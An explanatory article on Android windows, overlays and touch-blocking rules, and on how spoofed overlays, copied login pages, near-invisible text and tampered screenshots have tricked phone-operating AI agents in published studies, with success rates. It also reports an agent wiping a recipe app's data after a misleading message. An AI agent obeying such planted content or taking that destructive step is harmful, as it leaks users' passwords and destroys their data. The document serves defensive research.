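# Can Android's window information protect phone-operating AI agents from spoofed overlays?

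## Windows, overlays and agents that operate phones

A mobile GUI agent is an AI system that operates a phone by reading its screen, deciding what to do next, and tapping, swiping or typing. On Android, several programs usually share the screen. One app draws the main part, the system draws the bars at the top and bottom, and a second app may have drawn something over the first. A hostile app can use this to show a spoofed screen, which looks as if it belongs to another app or to the system, and an agent that trusts what it sees may type a password into it. Android keeps a record of which app owns each part of the display. How far that record could protect an agent depends on how Android assembles the screen, how it routes touches to apps, and how much of this the agent can observe.

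### How Android builds a screen

The basic unit of the Android interface is the window, a rectangular surface on which one app or the system draws. *What the App is That?*, a 2015 study of interface deception on Android by Bianchi, Corbetta and colleagues, describes the usual layout, in which the status bar at the top, the navigation bar at the bottom and the app in between each have their own window. A window contains elements such as buttons, text fields and images. App developers seldom create windows directly. They define activities, which are ordinary full app screens such as an inbox or a login page, and the system provides the window. Android keeps the activities of all running apps in a stack and shows the top one. By default, the Back button removes that activity and shows the one beneath it.

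Two system components turn the windows into the image on the screen. According to the Android Open Source Project's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*, WindowManager oversees each window's position, stacking order and input, among other things. When an app comes to the foreground, WindowManager obtains a layer for it, gives the app a surface to draw on, and keeps control of how that surface appears on the screen. The app therefore chooses the pixels inside its window, but the system makes the final decision on where the window goes. Between display refreshes, SurfaceFlinger collects the latest drawing from every visible layer and combines the layers into one image, with help from the phone's display hardware where possible.

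Every window has a type, which largely determines how high it sits in the stack. Android Developers' *LayoutParams*, Google's reference page for window settings, numbers the types from 1 to 99 for application windows, 1000 to 1999 for sub-windows attached to a parent, such as panels, and 2000 to 2999 for system windows. The same settings include a field for the package that owns the window. A package name, such as com.example.bank, identifies an installed app, and a phone cannot have two apps with the same package name installed at once.

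A touch reaches the system as a pair of coordinates, and Android has to find the window it belongs to. The Android Open Source Project's code checks the windows from front to back and stops at the first one that accepts a touch at that point. The window must be visible, be on the right display, not be set as untouchable, and have a touchable region that contains the point. The search skips some system windows that only monitor touches, and there is an exception for styluses. In late 2025, Wu (2025), a Google engineer, added another condition: a window that its app declares opaque but that appears at less than half opacity no longer receives touches, because it is probably fading out.

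Android skips untouchable windows when it searches for the window that should receive a touch, but those windows stay visible, so the app that drew the pixels under a finger may not be the app that receives the touch. A window can also receive touches where it draws nothing. By default, a window that can take keyboard focus consumes touches outside its bounds, unless its app sets an option that lets them through to the windows behind.

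### Overlays and ordinary activities

An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another app's window. Since Android 8, non-system apps have had a single window type for overlays. Windows of this type appear above all activities but below critical system windows such as the status bar and the keyboard, and an app needs the SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW permission to create them.

Android counts this permission among its special permissions, which guard particularly sensitive resources. Android Developers' *Request special permissions* explains that the user has to switch it on for each app in the phone's settings, rather than in a pop-up dialog. Google's Android Developers guidance on tapjacking, the practice of tricking a user into tapping a disguised control, says that Android has required explicit consent since Android 6. But CommonsWare's *SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, Android O, and Disappointment*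 (2017) reported that from version 6.0.1, apps that requested the permission received it automatically, with no notice to the user, and called this a very poor decision for security.

Most overlays are harmless. The best-known are the "chat heads" of Facebook Messenger, small round portraits that float over whatever is open. Other apps keep a drawer at the edge of the screen that slides out on demand. Screen dimmers cover the entire screen, including other apps' interfaces, with a dark, see-through window that lets touches pass to the app below.

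Google has tried to move such features away from the overlay permission. In 2019 XDA Developers' *Bubbles in Android Q will fully replace the overlay API* reported a plan to retire the permission in favour of bubbles, a built-in form of floating conversation. Messenger made the switch, and its developers told the Android Developers Blog (2020) that the new version was much simpler to maintain. The permission still exists, though, and Google's reference still documents it. Bubbles also float on top of other apps' content, and by May 2026 Google had opened them to every app that follows its rules for sharing the screen. It is normal for one app's window to appear in front of another's on an Android phone, and this is probably becoming more common.

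A hostile app can take over the display without an overlay by opening an activity, which normally fills the screen and needs no overlay permission. Bianchi and colleagues, working mainly with Android 4.4, found several conditions under which a new activity would appear above those of other apps without any permission. Android 10 and later restrict background apps from opening activities, which closes part of that route. Google's tapjacking guidance still warns of an "activity sandwich", an attack that a defence looking only for overlays would miss. In this attack, a malicious app that the user has opened brings up a screen from the victim app and partly covers it with an activity of its own.

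### How agents observe and act

Nearly all agents run the same loop of observing, reasoning and acting. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents that work from a separate computer. The user gives a task in plain language, such as looking up a particular train's timetable. The agent requests a screenshot from the phone and copies it to the computer. It often draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields, then sends the image, the task and the history of earlier steps to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both pictures and text. The model returns a structured decision, such as tapping element 3 or typing a word. The agent translates this into a command for the phone, the display changes, and the loop begins again. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete, an error stops it, or it reaches its maximum number of rounds.

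Agents can observe the phone in three ways:

- Some use screenshots alone. Four of the five open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues tested belong here, and they typically act by sending screen coordinates.
- Some use the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, texts and other elements that apps expose to screen readers and similar tools. These agents pick an element from the list, so they need not aim at a point in a picture.
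- Hybrid agents combine the two. The fifth agent in the study, MobA, supplements its screenshots with a description of the interface's structure.

The tree carries more than the picture does, but it has gaps. Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Coati*, present a hybrid agent that prefers the tree when it contains enough labelled and usable elements. For games, custom drawings and some embedded web pages it does not, and a model has to read the screenshot instead. They write each observation as

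o = (I, U, p, f)

where I is the screenshot, U the accessibility tree (possibly empty or partial), p the app in the foreground and f the state of the input focus. The third term already says something about ownership, and no screenshot contains it. It is a coarse signal, however. An overlay can cover an activity without replacing it, so the foreground app may still be the bank while another app's window hides the bank's screen. Nor do the labels in the tree settle the matter, because each app supplies the labels of its own elements, and a false login button can have the same text as a real one.

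Most research agents run on a computer and connect to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that can capture the screen and send input. The user must first enable debugging on the phone, and Ying and colleagues think this puts such agents out of reach of ordinary people. Their own system, Coati, runs on the phone as an accessibility service, an app that the user has allowed to read other apps' interfaces and act in them. Android created these services for people with disabilities. Agents do not seem to lose much ability without ADB. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, Ying and colleagues measured a rival agent, Artemis, at 77.6% success with accessibility access only and 76.5% when it could also use ADB. Coati reached 86.5%.

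Phone makers have a third option, which could in principle be to give their own agents access to window records that ordinary apps may not read. Zhang and colleagues name Xiaomi's XiaoAi, ByteDance's Doubao and Samsung's Bixby as agents that come with the device and have privileged access to system services and protected programming interfaces. An outside developer working from a screenshot lacks this access.

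### Why a screenshot cannot settle ownership

According to the Android Open Source Project's account of screen recording, SurfaceFlinger merges the drawings of separate apps into a single buffer before the video encoder receives anything. A screenshot is flat in the same way, so it has no separate layers for an agent to inspect.

A little arithmetic makes the loss exact. Suppose that at some point on the display the upper window has colour A and opacity α, where 1 means fully opaque and 0 fully transparent, and that whatever lies beneath has colour B. The colour in the picture is then

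C = αA + (1 − α)B.

When α = 1, the second term is zero and the picture shows only A. The formula does not include the owner of the upper window. If two apps draw the same colours at the same points, their screenshots will be identical, and any method that takes only the screenshot as input must give the same answer for both, however strong its vision model. A stronger model may notice a wrong font or an outdated logo in a careless copy, and an agent that remembers its earlier steps may recognise that a login page is unexpected. These clues depend on how good the forgery is, and a perfect copy leaves none in the image.

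Bianchi and colleagues illustrate this with a banking app. A user installs a game without knowing it is malicious. The game runs in the background until the user opens the banking app, then takes over the foreground with a copy of the bank's screen. The display looks the same throughout the switch, so the user types the bank password into the game.

Zhang and colleagues built an equivalent attack on agents using WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. The user asks the agent to pay a bill and includes the password in the request. When the agent opens WeChat, a malicious app covers it with an activity that copies the WeChat login page. All five agents in the study entered the password into the copy. In this test, the malicious app had permission to run as an accessibility service, which it used to detect when WeChat opened, but the fake page was an ordinary activity. The only important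 difference between the real page and the copy was which app owned the front window, and the agents' screenshots could not show this.

### Window provenance and the four-part question

Window provenance is the system's record of which app owns a window, what type of window it is and where it sits in the stack. Whether it could have stopped the WeChat deception depends on whether Android holds this information, whether the agent can read it, whether it is still true when the agent taps, and whether it distinguishes a hostile window from a harmless one.

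There is little doubt that Android keeps records of its windows and their owners. It needs them to stack windows and deliver touches, and the code that delivers touches stores the process and user ID of each window's owner. (A user ID here normally identifies an installed app, not a person.) Android also warns an app when a touch reaches it while another app's window covers part of its own.

The information is harder for an agent to read because Android prepares it for its own use and for the app that receives the touch. An accessibility service can request a list of the windows on screen. An agent that receives only an image over ADB doesn't have that list, even if ADB might be able to fetch more.

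An agent usually calls a large model between capturing the screen and tapping it, and any app may open or close a window in that interval. Android searches for the topmost window again when the tap arrives, so the agent can touch something other than what it saw in the capture, even if the capture was accurate.

The fourth question may be the hardest to answer. A package name identifies an installed app but does not show what its developer intends, and Bianchi and colleagues point out that no central authority checks what developers put in the certificates they use to sign their apps. Behaviour is not a reliable guide either, because they found that many benign apps use the same functions as the attacks. An app locker, for example, waits for a protected app to open and then covers it with a request for a PIN. A password-stealing app would cover it in the same way, so the two look very similar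 in code. An agent could catch the copied WeChat page by stopping whenever the window in front does not belong to the app it expects. But it would also stop for windows the user had put there on purpose, such as a dimmer, a chat bubble or an app locker.

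## Spoofed screens that have deceived mobile agents

The copied WeChat page was one of seven attacks that Zhang and colleagues reported in July 2026 against five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They ran each attack 20 times per agent, using a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15, and left both phones' normal protections in place. AppAgent, AppAgentX and MobA used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mobile-Agent-v3 used Qwen3-VL, and Open-AutoGLM used a small model with nine billion parameters. In another of the seven attacks, the hostile app wrote text on the screen so faintly that people would miss it. Both this attack and the copied page worked almost every time, but only the faint text is certain to leave evidence in the screenshot.

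### A login page that belonged to another app

In the measured trials, the agents were told to log in to WeChat, a simpler instruction than in the bill-payment example. The fake login page appeared within 50 milliseconds of WeChat opening. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success for the attacker if the agent tried to enter credentials there, and all five agents did so in all 20 trials. In the full version of the attack, the fake page then closes to reveal the real WeChat, so a user who picks up the phone a moment later sees nothing unusual.

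The fake page was an activity, although Zhang and colleagues sometimes call it an overlay. A check for overlay-type windows alone would have missed it, and revoking every app's overlay permission would not have stopped it from appearing.

The hostile app's accessibility access may also have helped it get around Android's limits on opening activities from the background, so the result doesn't show how well an app with no permissions would do.

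The trials also favored the attacker because the agent had just been told to log in, so it expected a login page. An agent that was already signed in would have more reason to doubt one. Zhang and colleagues present their 20 trials as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of how often it would succeed in ordinary use.

### Text too faint for people to notice

The hostile app used an overlay to show the faint text. Zhang and colleagues drew the phrase "This is a line of text" over the screen at opacities from 2% to 20%, and tested whether six models could read it. They cite an estimate that people usually miss text below about 5% opacity. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read the phrase in every trial at every opacity. Qwen3-VL-Plus missed it once in 20 trials at 2%. AutoGLM-Phone, the smallest model, missed it twice at 2% and once at 5%. OpenAI, Anthropic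 and Google have all released stronger models since, and there is little reason to expect those to read faint text less well.

The blending formula from the previous section explains why this works. On the usual scale, where black is 0 and white is 255, black text at 5% opacity on a white page gives

C = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 255 ≈ 242.

At 2% the result is about 250. A person sees a white page in both cases, but the file stores 242 or 250 instead of 255, and a vision model takes those values as input.

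The test phrase contained no instruction, so an agent's ability to read it does not show that the agent would obey faint text. In a separate demonstration, Zhang and colleagues used a faint imitation system notice to make AppAgent wait before taking its next screenshot. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence, using misleading text and decoy buttons built into apps before release. The text differed from its background by 12 colour levels, almost the same as black text at 5% opacity on white. In live tests with five agent frameworks and three models, the agents chose the decoy in 67.2% of tasks on average, a figure that also includes attacks through hidden accessibility text. None of the 195 people in the user study noticed the faint text unprompted.

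The two kinds of faint text look alike in a screenshot, but they differ in which app owns the window containing them. Zhang and colleagues put their text in an overlay, so Android had a record of a second app's window above the first. Li and colleagues put theirs inside the window of the app that the agent was using. A check of window owners could therefore have detected the overlay but would have missed the text inside the app's own window.

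Both teams also hid content in parts of the screen image that the phone's hardware covers. A screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes pixels behind a camera cutout or beyond a rounded corner. All five agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests read text hidden in the corners.

An agent can defend against these tricks using only the screenshot. It can mask the corners of each image, or raise the contrast before the model sees it, which either makes faint text obvious or washes it out. Zhang and colleagues describe the contrast adjustment as partial protection. The adjustment can work only because the screenshot contains something that the genuine screen would not.

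### What pixels cannot reveal

The copied login page may contain no such trace. Deceptions can be visible, faint or pixel-identical, depending on how the agent's screenshots compare with those from an uncompromised phone. In a visible deception, such as a crude pop-up, a person would notice the differences. In a faint deception, people miss the differences but software can measure them. A deception is pixel-identical if a phone with no hostile app at work could have produced exactly the same series of screenshots during the same task. A better vision model can help with visible and faint deceptions, but not with pixel-identical ones.

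An agent can compare the picture only with what the real app could show, because the picture contains nothing of the window underneath. If a fake login page covers WeChat's list of chats, the agent can't see the list, and the login page is plausible because WeChat has a genuine one.

The screen can look pixel-identical to the genuine app when the overlay is an opaque window showing an exact copy, or when it is completely transparent. In the transparent case, α = 0 and the blending formula reduces to C = B, so every pixel comes from the genuine app. The picture is accurate, and the agent is deceived only about where its tap goes.

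Zhang and colleagues' result is limited evidence here, because it shows that the agents missed the deception but not that the image contained no sign of it. The researchers describe their page as a visual replica of WeChat's, but we can't judge how exact it was from the agents' behaviour, since GPT-4o might have typed a password into a careless copy as well.

Asking the user to approve sensitive steps does not fully protect the agent either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent usually has to recognise a step as sensitive before it asks, and it judges this from the manipulated screenshot. They would instead always require approval for certain types of action. They also suggest checking that the foreground app is the one the task calls for, which requires information from outside the screenshot.

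In another of the seven attacks, an app with storage permission altered the saved screenshot before the agent's computer collected it. This succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against each of four agents. It did not apply to MobA, which sends screenshots straight to the computer without saving them on the phone. The display itself was correct throughout, so a record of its windows would have shown nothing unusual.

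### Overlays and pop-ups in larger tests

The most direct evidence on overlay windows comes from an older paper, *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It tested nine agents: five research frameworks, all running on GPT-4o, and four commercial agents, labelled A to D. The test apps drew floating windows above other apps. The researchers assumed that a hostile app would get the overlay permission by persuading the user or simply asking.

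Four of the attacks by Wu and colleagues are relevant to spoofed screens. The first placed a transparent overlay over a real button and intercepted the agent's tap. The second showed a pop-up a few milliseconds before the tap, after the agent had chosen where to press. The third placed a forged button or search field near the real one. The fourth displayed text that told the agent to do something else. The table gives the number of successful attacks they reported in 10 trials.

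| Agent | Transparent overlay | Late pop-up | Forged button or field | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Mobile-Agent | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| AppAgent | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| DroidBot-GPT | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent D, using screenshots | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
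| Agent D, using interface structure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Wu and colleagues' results, transparent overlays and pop-ups each defeated seven of the nine agents, and Agent A resisted both, though they write in their introduction that every agent fell to these attacks.

The transparent overlay either always worked or never did, as one would expect of an attack that leaves the picture unchanged. Forged buttons and misleading text had much more varied success, which depended partly on how the agent observed the phone. Agent D shows this most clearly because it has two modes. When it read the interface's structure instead of screenshots, the forged buttons and misleading text stopped working. The transparent overlay still caught every tap, so an agent that can list an app's buttons evidently also needs to know which window lies on top of them.

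The transparent overlays, forged buttons and misleading text were all in real windows that belonged to the test app, so Android would have had a record of them. The pop-up is a less clear case because Wu and colleagues triggered it from the notification bar, and Android's own interface normally draws notifications. Android would then probably record the system as the owner, not the app that sent the notification. The pop-up also depended on timing, as do the Action Rebinding attacks described in *Mind the Gap* (2026).

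Another attack used a floating window to take the screen's focus and disrupt the interface structure that some agents read. It succeeded in at least 9 of 10 trials against AutoDroid, AppAgent, DroidBot-GPT and Agents A, B and C, mostly by stopping the task. Mobile-Agent and Mobile-Agent-v2, which used only screenshots, were immune. Reading window or interface data gives an agent more information but also gives an attacker something new to interfere with.

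Wu and colleagues then added defences to Mobile-Agent-v2. They tied each action more closely to the interface's structure, compared on-screen text more strictly with the user's instruction, and checked the screen again before acting. Successful attacks fell from 10 to none for transparent overlays and late pop-ups, from 9 to 2 for forged buttons, and from 10 to 2 for misleading text. These results are encouraging, but they are reported only for all the defences together. Wu and colleagues also say the transparent window leaves the interface's structure unchanged, so it is unclear which check stopped it.

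*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that covers more models. It has 110 cases in Android emulators, across 14 apps. In 75 of them, a deceptive overlay or pop-up text message appears while the agent is working. The other 35 test how the agent responds to harmful user instructions and handles sensitive information already on the phone. A helper app draws the deceptive element when the agent takes a chosen step, such as opening a particular app, so the overlays are real windows of a second app. Some cases instead send the agent's browser to a phishing website, where the window in front would be the browser's own.

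Chen and colleagues measure what they call the vulnerability rate, which leaves out cases where the agent failed for reasons unrelated to the attack:

vulnerability rate = (full successes + partial successes) / (all cases − unrelated failures).

In 110 test cases using the Mobile-Agent-v2 framework, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded fully in 6 and partially in 6. GPT-5 failed for unrelated reasons in another 37, and excluding those gives an attack success rate of 12/73, or about 16%. The rate was 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 55% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures include other types of attack, but Chen and colleagues found that overlays and pop-up messages were the most successful type. The developers of all these models have since released stronger ones.

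GPT-5's result suggests that better models can learn to reject visible deceptions. Having the same model deliberate more was a less reliable defense. A self-reflection step lowered GPT-4o's rate from 55% to 49%, but extended reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 40% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55% to 60%.

*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentHazard, a benchmark that assumes a different attacker, who writes a post or a product description and installs nothing on the phone. In emulator tests with seven agents and 58 tasks, misleading content written by human experts worked in 28.8% of cases on average, while a bare instruction such as "Click here!" worked in 9.8%. One agent, told to delete a single recipe, met a message that the task was infeasible and cleared all of the recipe app's data in an attempt to repair it. The tests mainly used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini,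 with DeepSeek-R1 for some text-based agents, and all three models now have stronger successors.

The 28.8% comes from tests in which the false content reached the agent as part of the genuine app, so it isn't evidence about overlays. A tool on the emulator did paint the content over the real element, but the test software also rewrote both the screenshot and the list of interface elements before the agent received them. This fairly imitates a malicious post, which window provenance would not expose because the post really does appear in the app's own window.

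Liu and colleagues tested pop-ups in a smaller experiment, using a detector based on GPT-4o-mini to look for suspicious content in screenshots. It flagged 98.3% of screens with floating windows, 37.9% of those where false content replaced a native element, and 10.3% of clean screens. Their conclusion that pop-ups are easy to catch holds for floating boxes with misleading messages, which look out of place, but it may not extend to a separate window that copies a whole login page.

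### The dispute over realism

In *Mobile Probe* (November 2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues leave overlays out of their tests. They accept that an overlay is reliable and can carry any message, but they consider the attack privileged because Android does not grant the overlay permission by default. They test two other attacks. One is malicious text in ordinary content such as emails and posts. The other is a fake dialog that a repackaged app, such as an unofficial ad-free version, shows inside its own activity.

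*MIRAGE* (2026) uses an even weaker attacker, who controls only user-generated content and changes nothing in the agent, the app or the operating system. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) likewise considers malicious content that the agent encounters inside ordinary apps. Liu and colleagues argue that pop-up windows usually need high system permissions, so most attackers on Android can't use them.

This last claim seems too strong. The overlay permission is sensitive, but ordinary apps can request it, and people have had harmless reasons to grant it, such as using chat heads or screen dimmers. Wu and colleagues think a hostile app could plausibly obtain it. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for accessibility access. They cite earlier research showing that users can be talked into enabling it for apps disguised as utilities, and other work that found malware abusing it at scale. They concede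 that people who install apps only from carefully vetted stores face less risk.

Jin and colleagues' choice is easier to defend as a rule for comparing agents, because an attack that needs no special permission applies to more phones. But the repackaged app works only if the victim has installed an unofficial copy of a shopping or messaging app, and it isn't clear that this is rarer than granting a permission. The copied WeChat page also doesn't fit their comparison, because it was neither an overlay nor a dialog inside the app that the agent meant to use. They would presumably exclude it anyway because it relied on accessibility access.

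The researchers tested Gemini-3.1-Pro, a combination of that model with the smaller UI-Ins-7B, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. When they reused overlay wording from GhostEI-Bench in fake dialogs, Gemini-3.1-Pro pressed the attacker's button in 2.6% of cases. When their system rewrote the wording to suit the task, with up to 15 attempts, the figure rose to 88.9%. With the same rewriting, it was 95.7% for the combination and 92.3% for GUI-Owl. Google has since released a newer Gemini, but the gap between 2.6% and 88.9% suggests that resisting stock pop-ups is weak evidence that a stronger model would resist tailored ones.

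Jin and colleagues exclude overlays from the attacks they study, yet their benchmark's test app uses overlays to imitate those attacks, drawing false text and dialogs above the real apps. A defence that checks window provenance by looking for foreign windows could therefore score very well in their emulator, but it would fail against the actual attacks, where the malicious text is in a real email and the dialog belongs to the app that the agent opened.

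The dispute therefore affects how useful window information would be. An attacker who covers one app with another's window usually needs a permission from the user, and Android records which app owns that window, so the agent could in principle check it. An attacker who only writes a post needs no permission and adds no window, which leaves the agent no new owner to check. If Jin and colleagues are right about which attackers agents will mostly meet, checking window ownership would help least against the most common ones, though it would still matter for the copied login page.

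## How Android decides which window owns a touch

Android already compares window owners every time someone touches the screen. It does this to protect the app that receives the touch, because another app may have covered the receiving app's buttons to mislead the user. Most of these checks probably still run when an agent does the tapping, but Google designed them to warn the covered app, and the agent doesn't receive the warning.

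### The path of a touch

Suppose a user taps "Confirm" in a banking app while another developer's screen dimmer covers the display. Android's input dispatcher skips the dimmer, which lets touches through, and selects the bank's window. It then checks whether any window above the bank's makes the tap suspect. Depending on the result, it drops the tap, delivers it with a warning attached, or delivers it as usual.

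The dispatcher ignores any window there that is invisible or belongs to the same app as the window receiving the touch. According to a comment in the copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation, which develops an Android-based phone system, the dispatcher ignores same-app windows because there is no security boundary inside a single user ID. It also ignores trusted overlays, such as the on-screen keyboard, which the Android Open Source Project's code allows to cover part of an app without setting off a warning. An ordinary app can't simply declare its own window trusted. *Change InputWindowInfo::isTrustedOverlay() to be permission and flag based* (Ye, 2020) made the system check for an internal permission before accepting such a declaration.

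Completely transparent windows are exempt too, if they let touches through. Rufino argues in *Exempt (0-opacity & NOT_TOUCHABLE) windows from occlusion detection* that people would be confused if an app ignored their taps because of a window they couldn't see. The exemption applies only when the opacity is exactly zero. A transparent window that accepts touches is not exempt, because it can intercept a tap meant for something else.

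All of this relies on the dispatcher having a complete list of what is on the screen, which it hasn't always had. *Include color layers in input list to fix tapjacking vulnerability* (Yang, 2024) added layers of plain colour to the list so that the dispatcher could work out more accurately what covers what. Before that fix, an app could apparently cover another with such a layer and escape the check.

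### The two obscured-touch flags

The warning is a flag on the motion event, which is the record of the touch that Android hands to the receiving app. There are two such flags, and Android Developers defines them as follows:

- FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED, the obscured flag, means that another visible window above the receiving window covers some or all of it, and that the touch passed through the covered area.
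- FLAG_WINDOW_IS_PARTIALLY_OBSCURED, the partially obscured flag, means that another visible window above the receiving window covers some or all of it, but that the touch did not pass through the covered area.

Which flag an app receives depends on whether the overlay covers the touched point, not on how much of the window it hides, so the word "partially" is a little misleading. If an overlay the size of a fingertip sits on the Confirm button in a bank's app and lets the tap through, the app receives the obscured flag. If an overlay hides the whole page except for the button, the app receives the partially obscured flag, even though the user can read almost nothing. In both cases, Google suggests that a security-sensitive app might drop the touch or take extra steps to confirm what the user wants.

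This odd division arose in stages. The obscured flag, introduced in Brown's *Add support for secure views*, has been public since Android 2.3. Android originally set it whenever another visible window covered any part of the touched window. Later, as screen layouts became more complex and windows overlapped more often, Google narrowed it to cases where something covered the touched point. As the Android Open Source Project's *Add new MotionEvent flag for partially obscured windows* describes, an attacker could then cover the text of a dialog, making a dangerous request look harmless, and leave the button clear. The partially obscured flag was added to close this gap.

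Google at first kept the partially obscured flag for Android's own dialogs because it planned to make the original flag more robust instead. The engineers' frustration shows in the early documentation, preserved in the e Foundation's copy, which says that, unlike the old flag, "this is actually true." Chrome's developers used the hidden flag anyway, through a technique for reaching code outside the public interface. Vishniakou then opened it to all developers in *Expose FLAG_WINDOW_IS_PARTIALLY_OBSCURED*, and it has been public since Android 10.

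The public documentation contained a mistake that could have misled those developers. It said that Android set the partially obscured flag "even if" the touch had not passed through the covered area, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the flag covered both situations and that checking it alone was enough. Rufino corrected the wording in *Adjust docs around obscured flags and filter touches API* and explained that Android only ever applies one of the two flags to a touch. The Android Open Source Project's record of the change that created the partially obscured flag shows that the code already worked this way. It checks the touched point first and looks at the rest of the window only if that point is clear. An app that followed the old wording and checked only the partially obscured flag would have missed an overlay directly on top of its button.

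### Touch filtering

An app has to respond to the obscured flag for it to have any effect, and touch filtering is the ready-made way to do so. A developer turns filtering on for a particular button or other element with the filterTouchesWhenObscured setting, and Android then discards any touch on that element that carries the flag. If filtering is off, the touch arrives with its flag and the button works as usual.

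The filter doesn't act on the partially obscured flag. According to Android Developers, Android has no default protections against attacks that leave the button uncovered. The site advises developers to check for the flag in their own code and ignore touches that carry it. They can do this by overriding onFilterTouchEventForSecurity, the method Android calls to filter touches, with a stricter version.

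Google doesn't seem to have explained why the filter leaves out the partially obscured flag, but the history suggests a reason. Brown introduced the filter together with the obscured flag, years before the partially obscured flag existed, and Google later narrowed the obscured flag because overlapping windows had become normal. If the filter also dropped partially obscured touches, it would undo that decision, and one chat bubble at the edge of the screen would disable every protected button in the app beneath it. Google considered the partially obscured flag suitable for system dialogs because it generally knew where they would appear and thought other apps were unlikely to overlap them, but an ordinary app can't count on either.

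Filtering affects agents even when there is no attack. An agent that taps a protected button under a harmless screen-dimming overlay may see no change on the screen. It cannot directly tell whether Android discarded the tap, the app is slow, or the tap missed, so it may well tap again. On recent versions of Android, the same setting can also restrict what some accessibility services may read and press, which is a separate problem for agents that depend on them.

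### Blocking untrusted touches

Before Android 12, the covered app alone decided whether to reject a touch that had passed through another app's window. Since Android 12, the system itself blocks a touch that passes through another app's window in an unsafe way, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. The covered app never receives the blocked touch, so this protection doesn't depend on its developer using touch filtering. Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* says the rule is on by default for all apps, including those written for older versions of Android.

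The rule applies to windows whose apps have chosen to let touches through. OmniROM's *Block untrusted touches in InputDispatcher*, a copy of the change in which Google added the rule, shows that Android treats most such windows strictly. If one of them belongs to a different app and lies over the touched point, the system blocks the touch, however faint the window is. There are several exceptions. The touch can pass through a window that:

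- belongs to the same app as the window receiving the touch
- is trusted, as the keyboard, the assistant's windows and the overlays of accessibility services are
- is invisible, or has an opacity of exactly zero
- is an overlay drawn with the SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW permission, if that app's overlays at the touched point have a combined opacity of 0.8 or less.

The exception for accessibility services is necessary because people with disabilities use tools that draw over everything. But it also covers a hostile app that the user has been persuaded to enable as an accessibility service, like the one in the WeChat test.

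Google later applied the opacity limit to animating windows too. Rufino explains in *Use opacity rule for animating windows* that a closing window often fades out slowly while letting touches through, and users had to wait for the fade to finish before they could press anything. An app's own animations of this kind can last at most three seconds, which Rufino considered safe.

The documentation of the window setting that lets touches through, in the e Foundation's copy, gives the rule for combining several overlays from one app:

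combined opacity = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₙ)

where α₁ to αₙ are the opacities of the separate windows. This follows from the blending formula: each window lets through a share 1 − α of what lies beneath it, the shares multiply, and the combined opacity is 1 minus the result.

Suppose an app puts two overlays on top of the bank's Confirm button, each with an opacity of 0.6. The first lets through 0.4 of the button's colour and the second lets through 0.4 of that, so

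combined opacity = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

This is above 0.8, so Android blocks the tap, although it would have allowed the tap through either overlay alone. Android calculates a separate total for each app and compares only the largest with the limit. If the overlays belonged to two different apps, the largest total would be 0.6, and the tap would reach the bank even though the button would be just as hard to see.

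The opacity in the formula applies to the whole window, and Android doesn't check what the app has drawn inside it. A dimmer that tints the screen only slightly grey therefore counts as completely opaque if its window's opacity is set to 1. This probably helps explain why the rule caused more trouble than Google had expected. The Android Open Source Project's *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE* records that some overlay apps stopped working properly and that a phone maker complained that it was badly affected. Google responded by automatically making such overlays 20% transparent. A single overlay of this type now stays within the limit, so touches pass through it, but it can no longer completely hide the app underneath.

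The change has a side effect that may be useful to agents. With an opacity of 0.8, the blending formula gives

C = 0.8A + 0.2B,

so a fifth of the covered app's colour remains in every pixel. If the overlay draws white over the bank's black text, the result is 204 instead of 255, which is easy to measure and not hard to see. A single pass-through overlay from an ordinary app will therefore usually leave a trace in the screenshot when it shows something very different from the app beneath it. An overlay that takes touches itself can still be fully opaque, because no touch passes through it and the rule doesn't apply.

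This is also why the rule didn't stop the copied WeChat page. The phones in that test could block untrusted touches, but the agents typed into a page that accepted the input, so there were none to block.

### Hiding other apps' overlays

Filtering and blocking act on the touch but leave the overlay on the screen. Since Android 12, an app can also call setHideOverlayWindows to ask the system to hide other apps' overlays while one of its own windows is showing. Google designed this feature with banking apps in mind. According to the Android Open Source Project's notes on Android 12, the app must declare the HIDE_OVERLAY_WINDOWS permission, which any app may do. An older permission for the same purpose was open only to privileged apps and those signed with the system's key.

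Android's developers use this protection on their own screens. Wang (2022), in *Hide non-system overlay window on ActivityPicker*, added it to a page in the Settings app. The dialog that asks the user whether to allow USB debugging, which ADB needs, adds a second defence. In the e Foundation's copy of its code, the dialog hides other apps' overlays and also refuses a press on the button that grants access if anything covers that button. Google evidently did not want to rely on one defence where a single tap could give another machine control of the phone.

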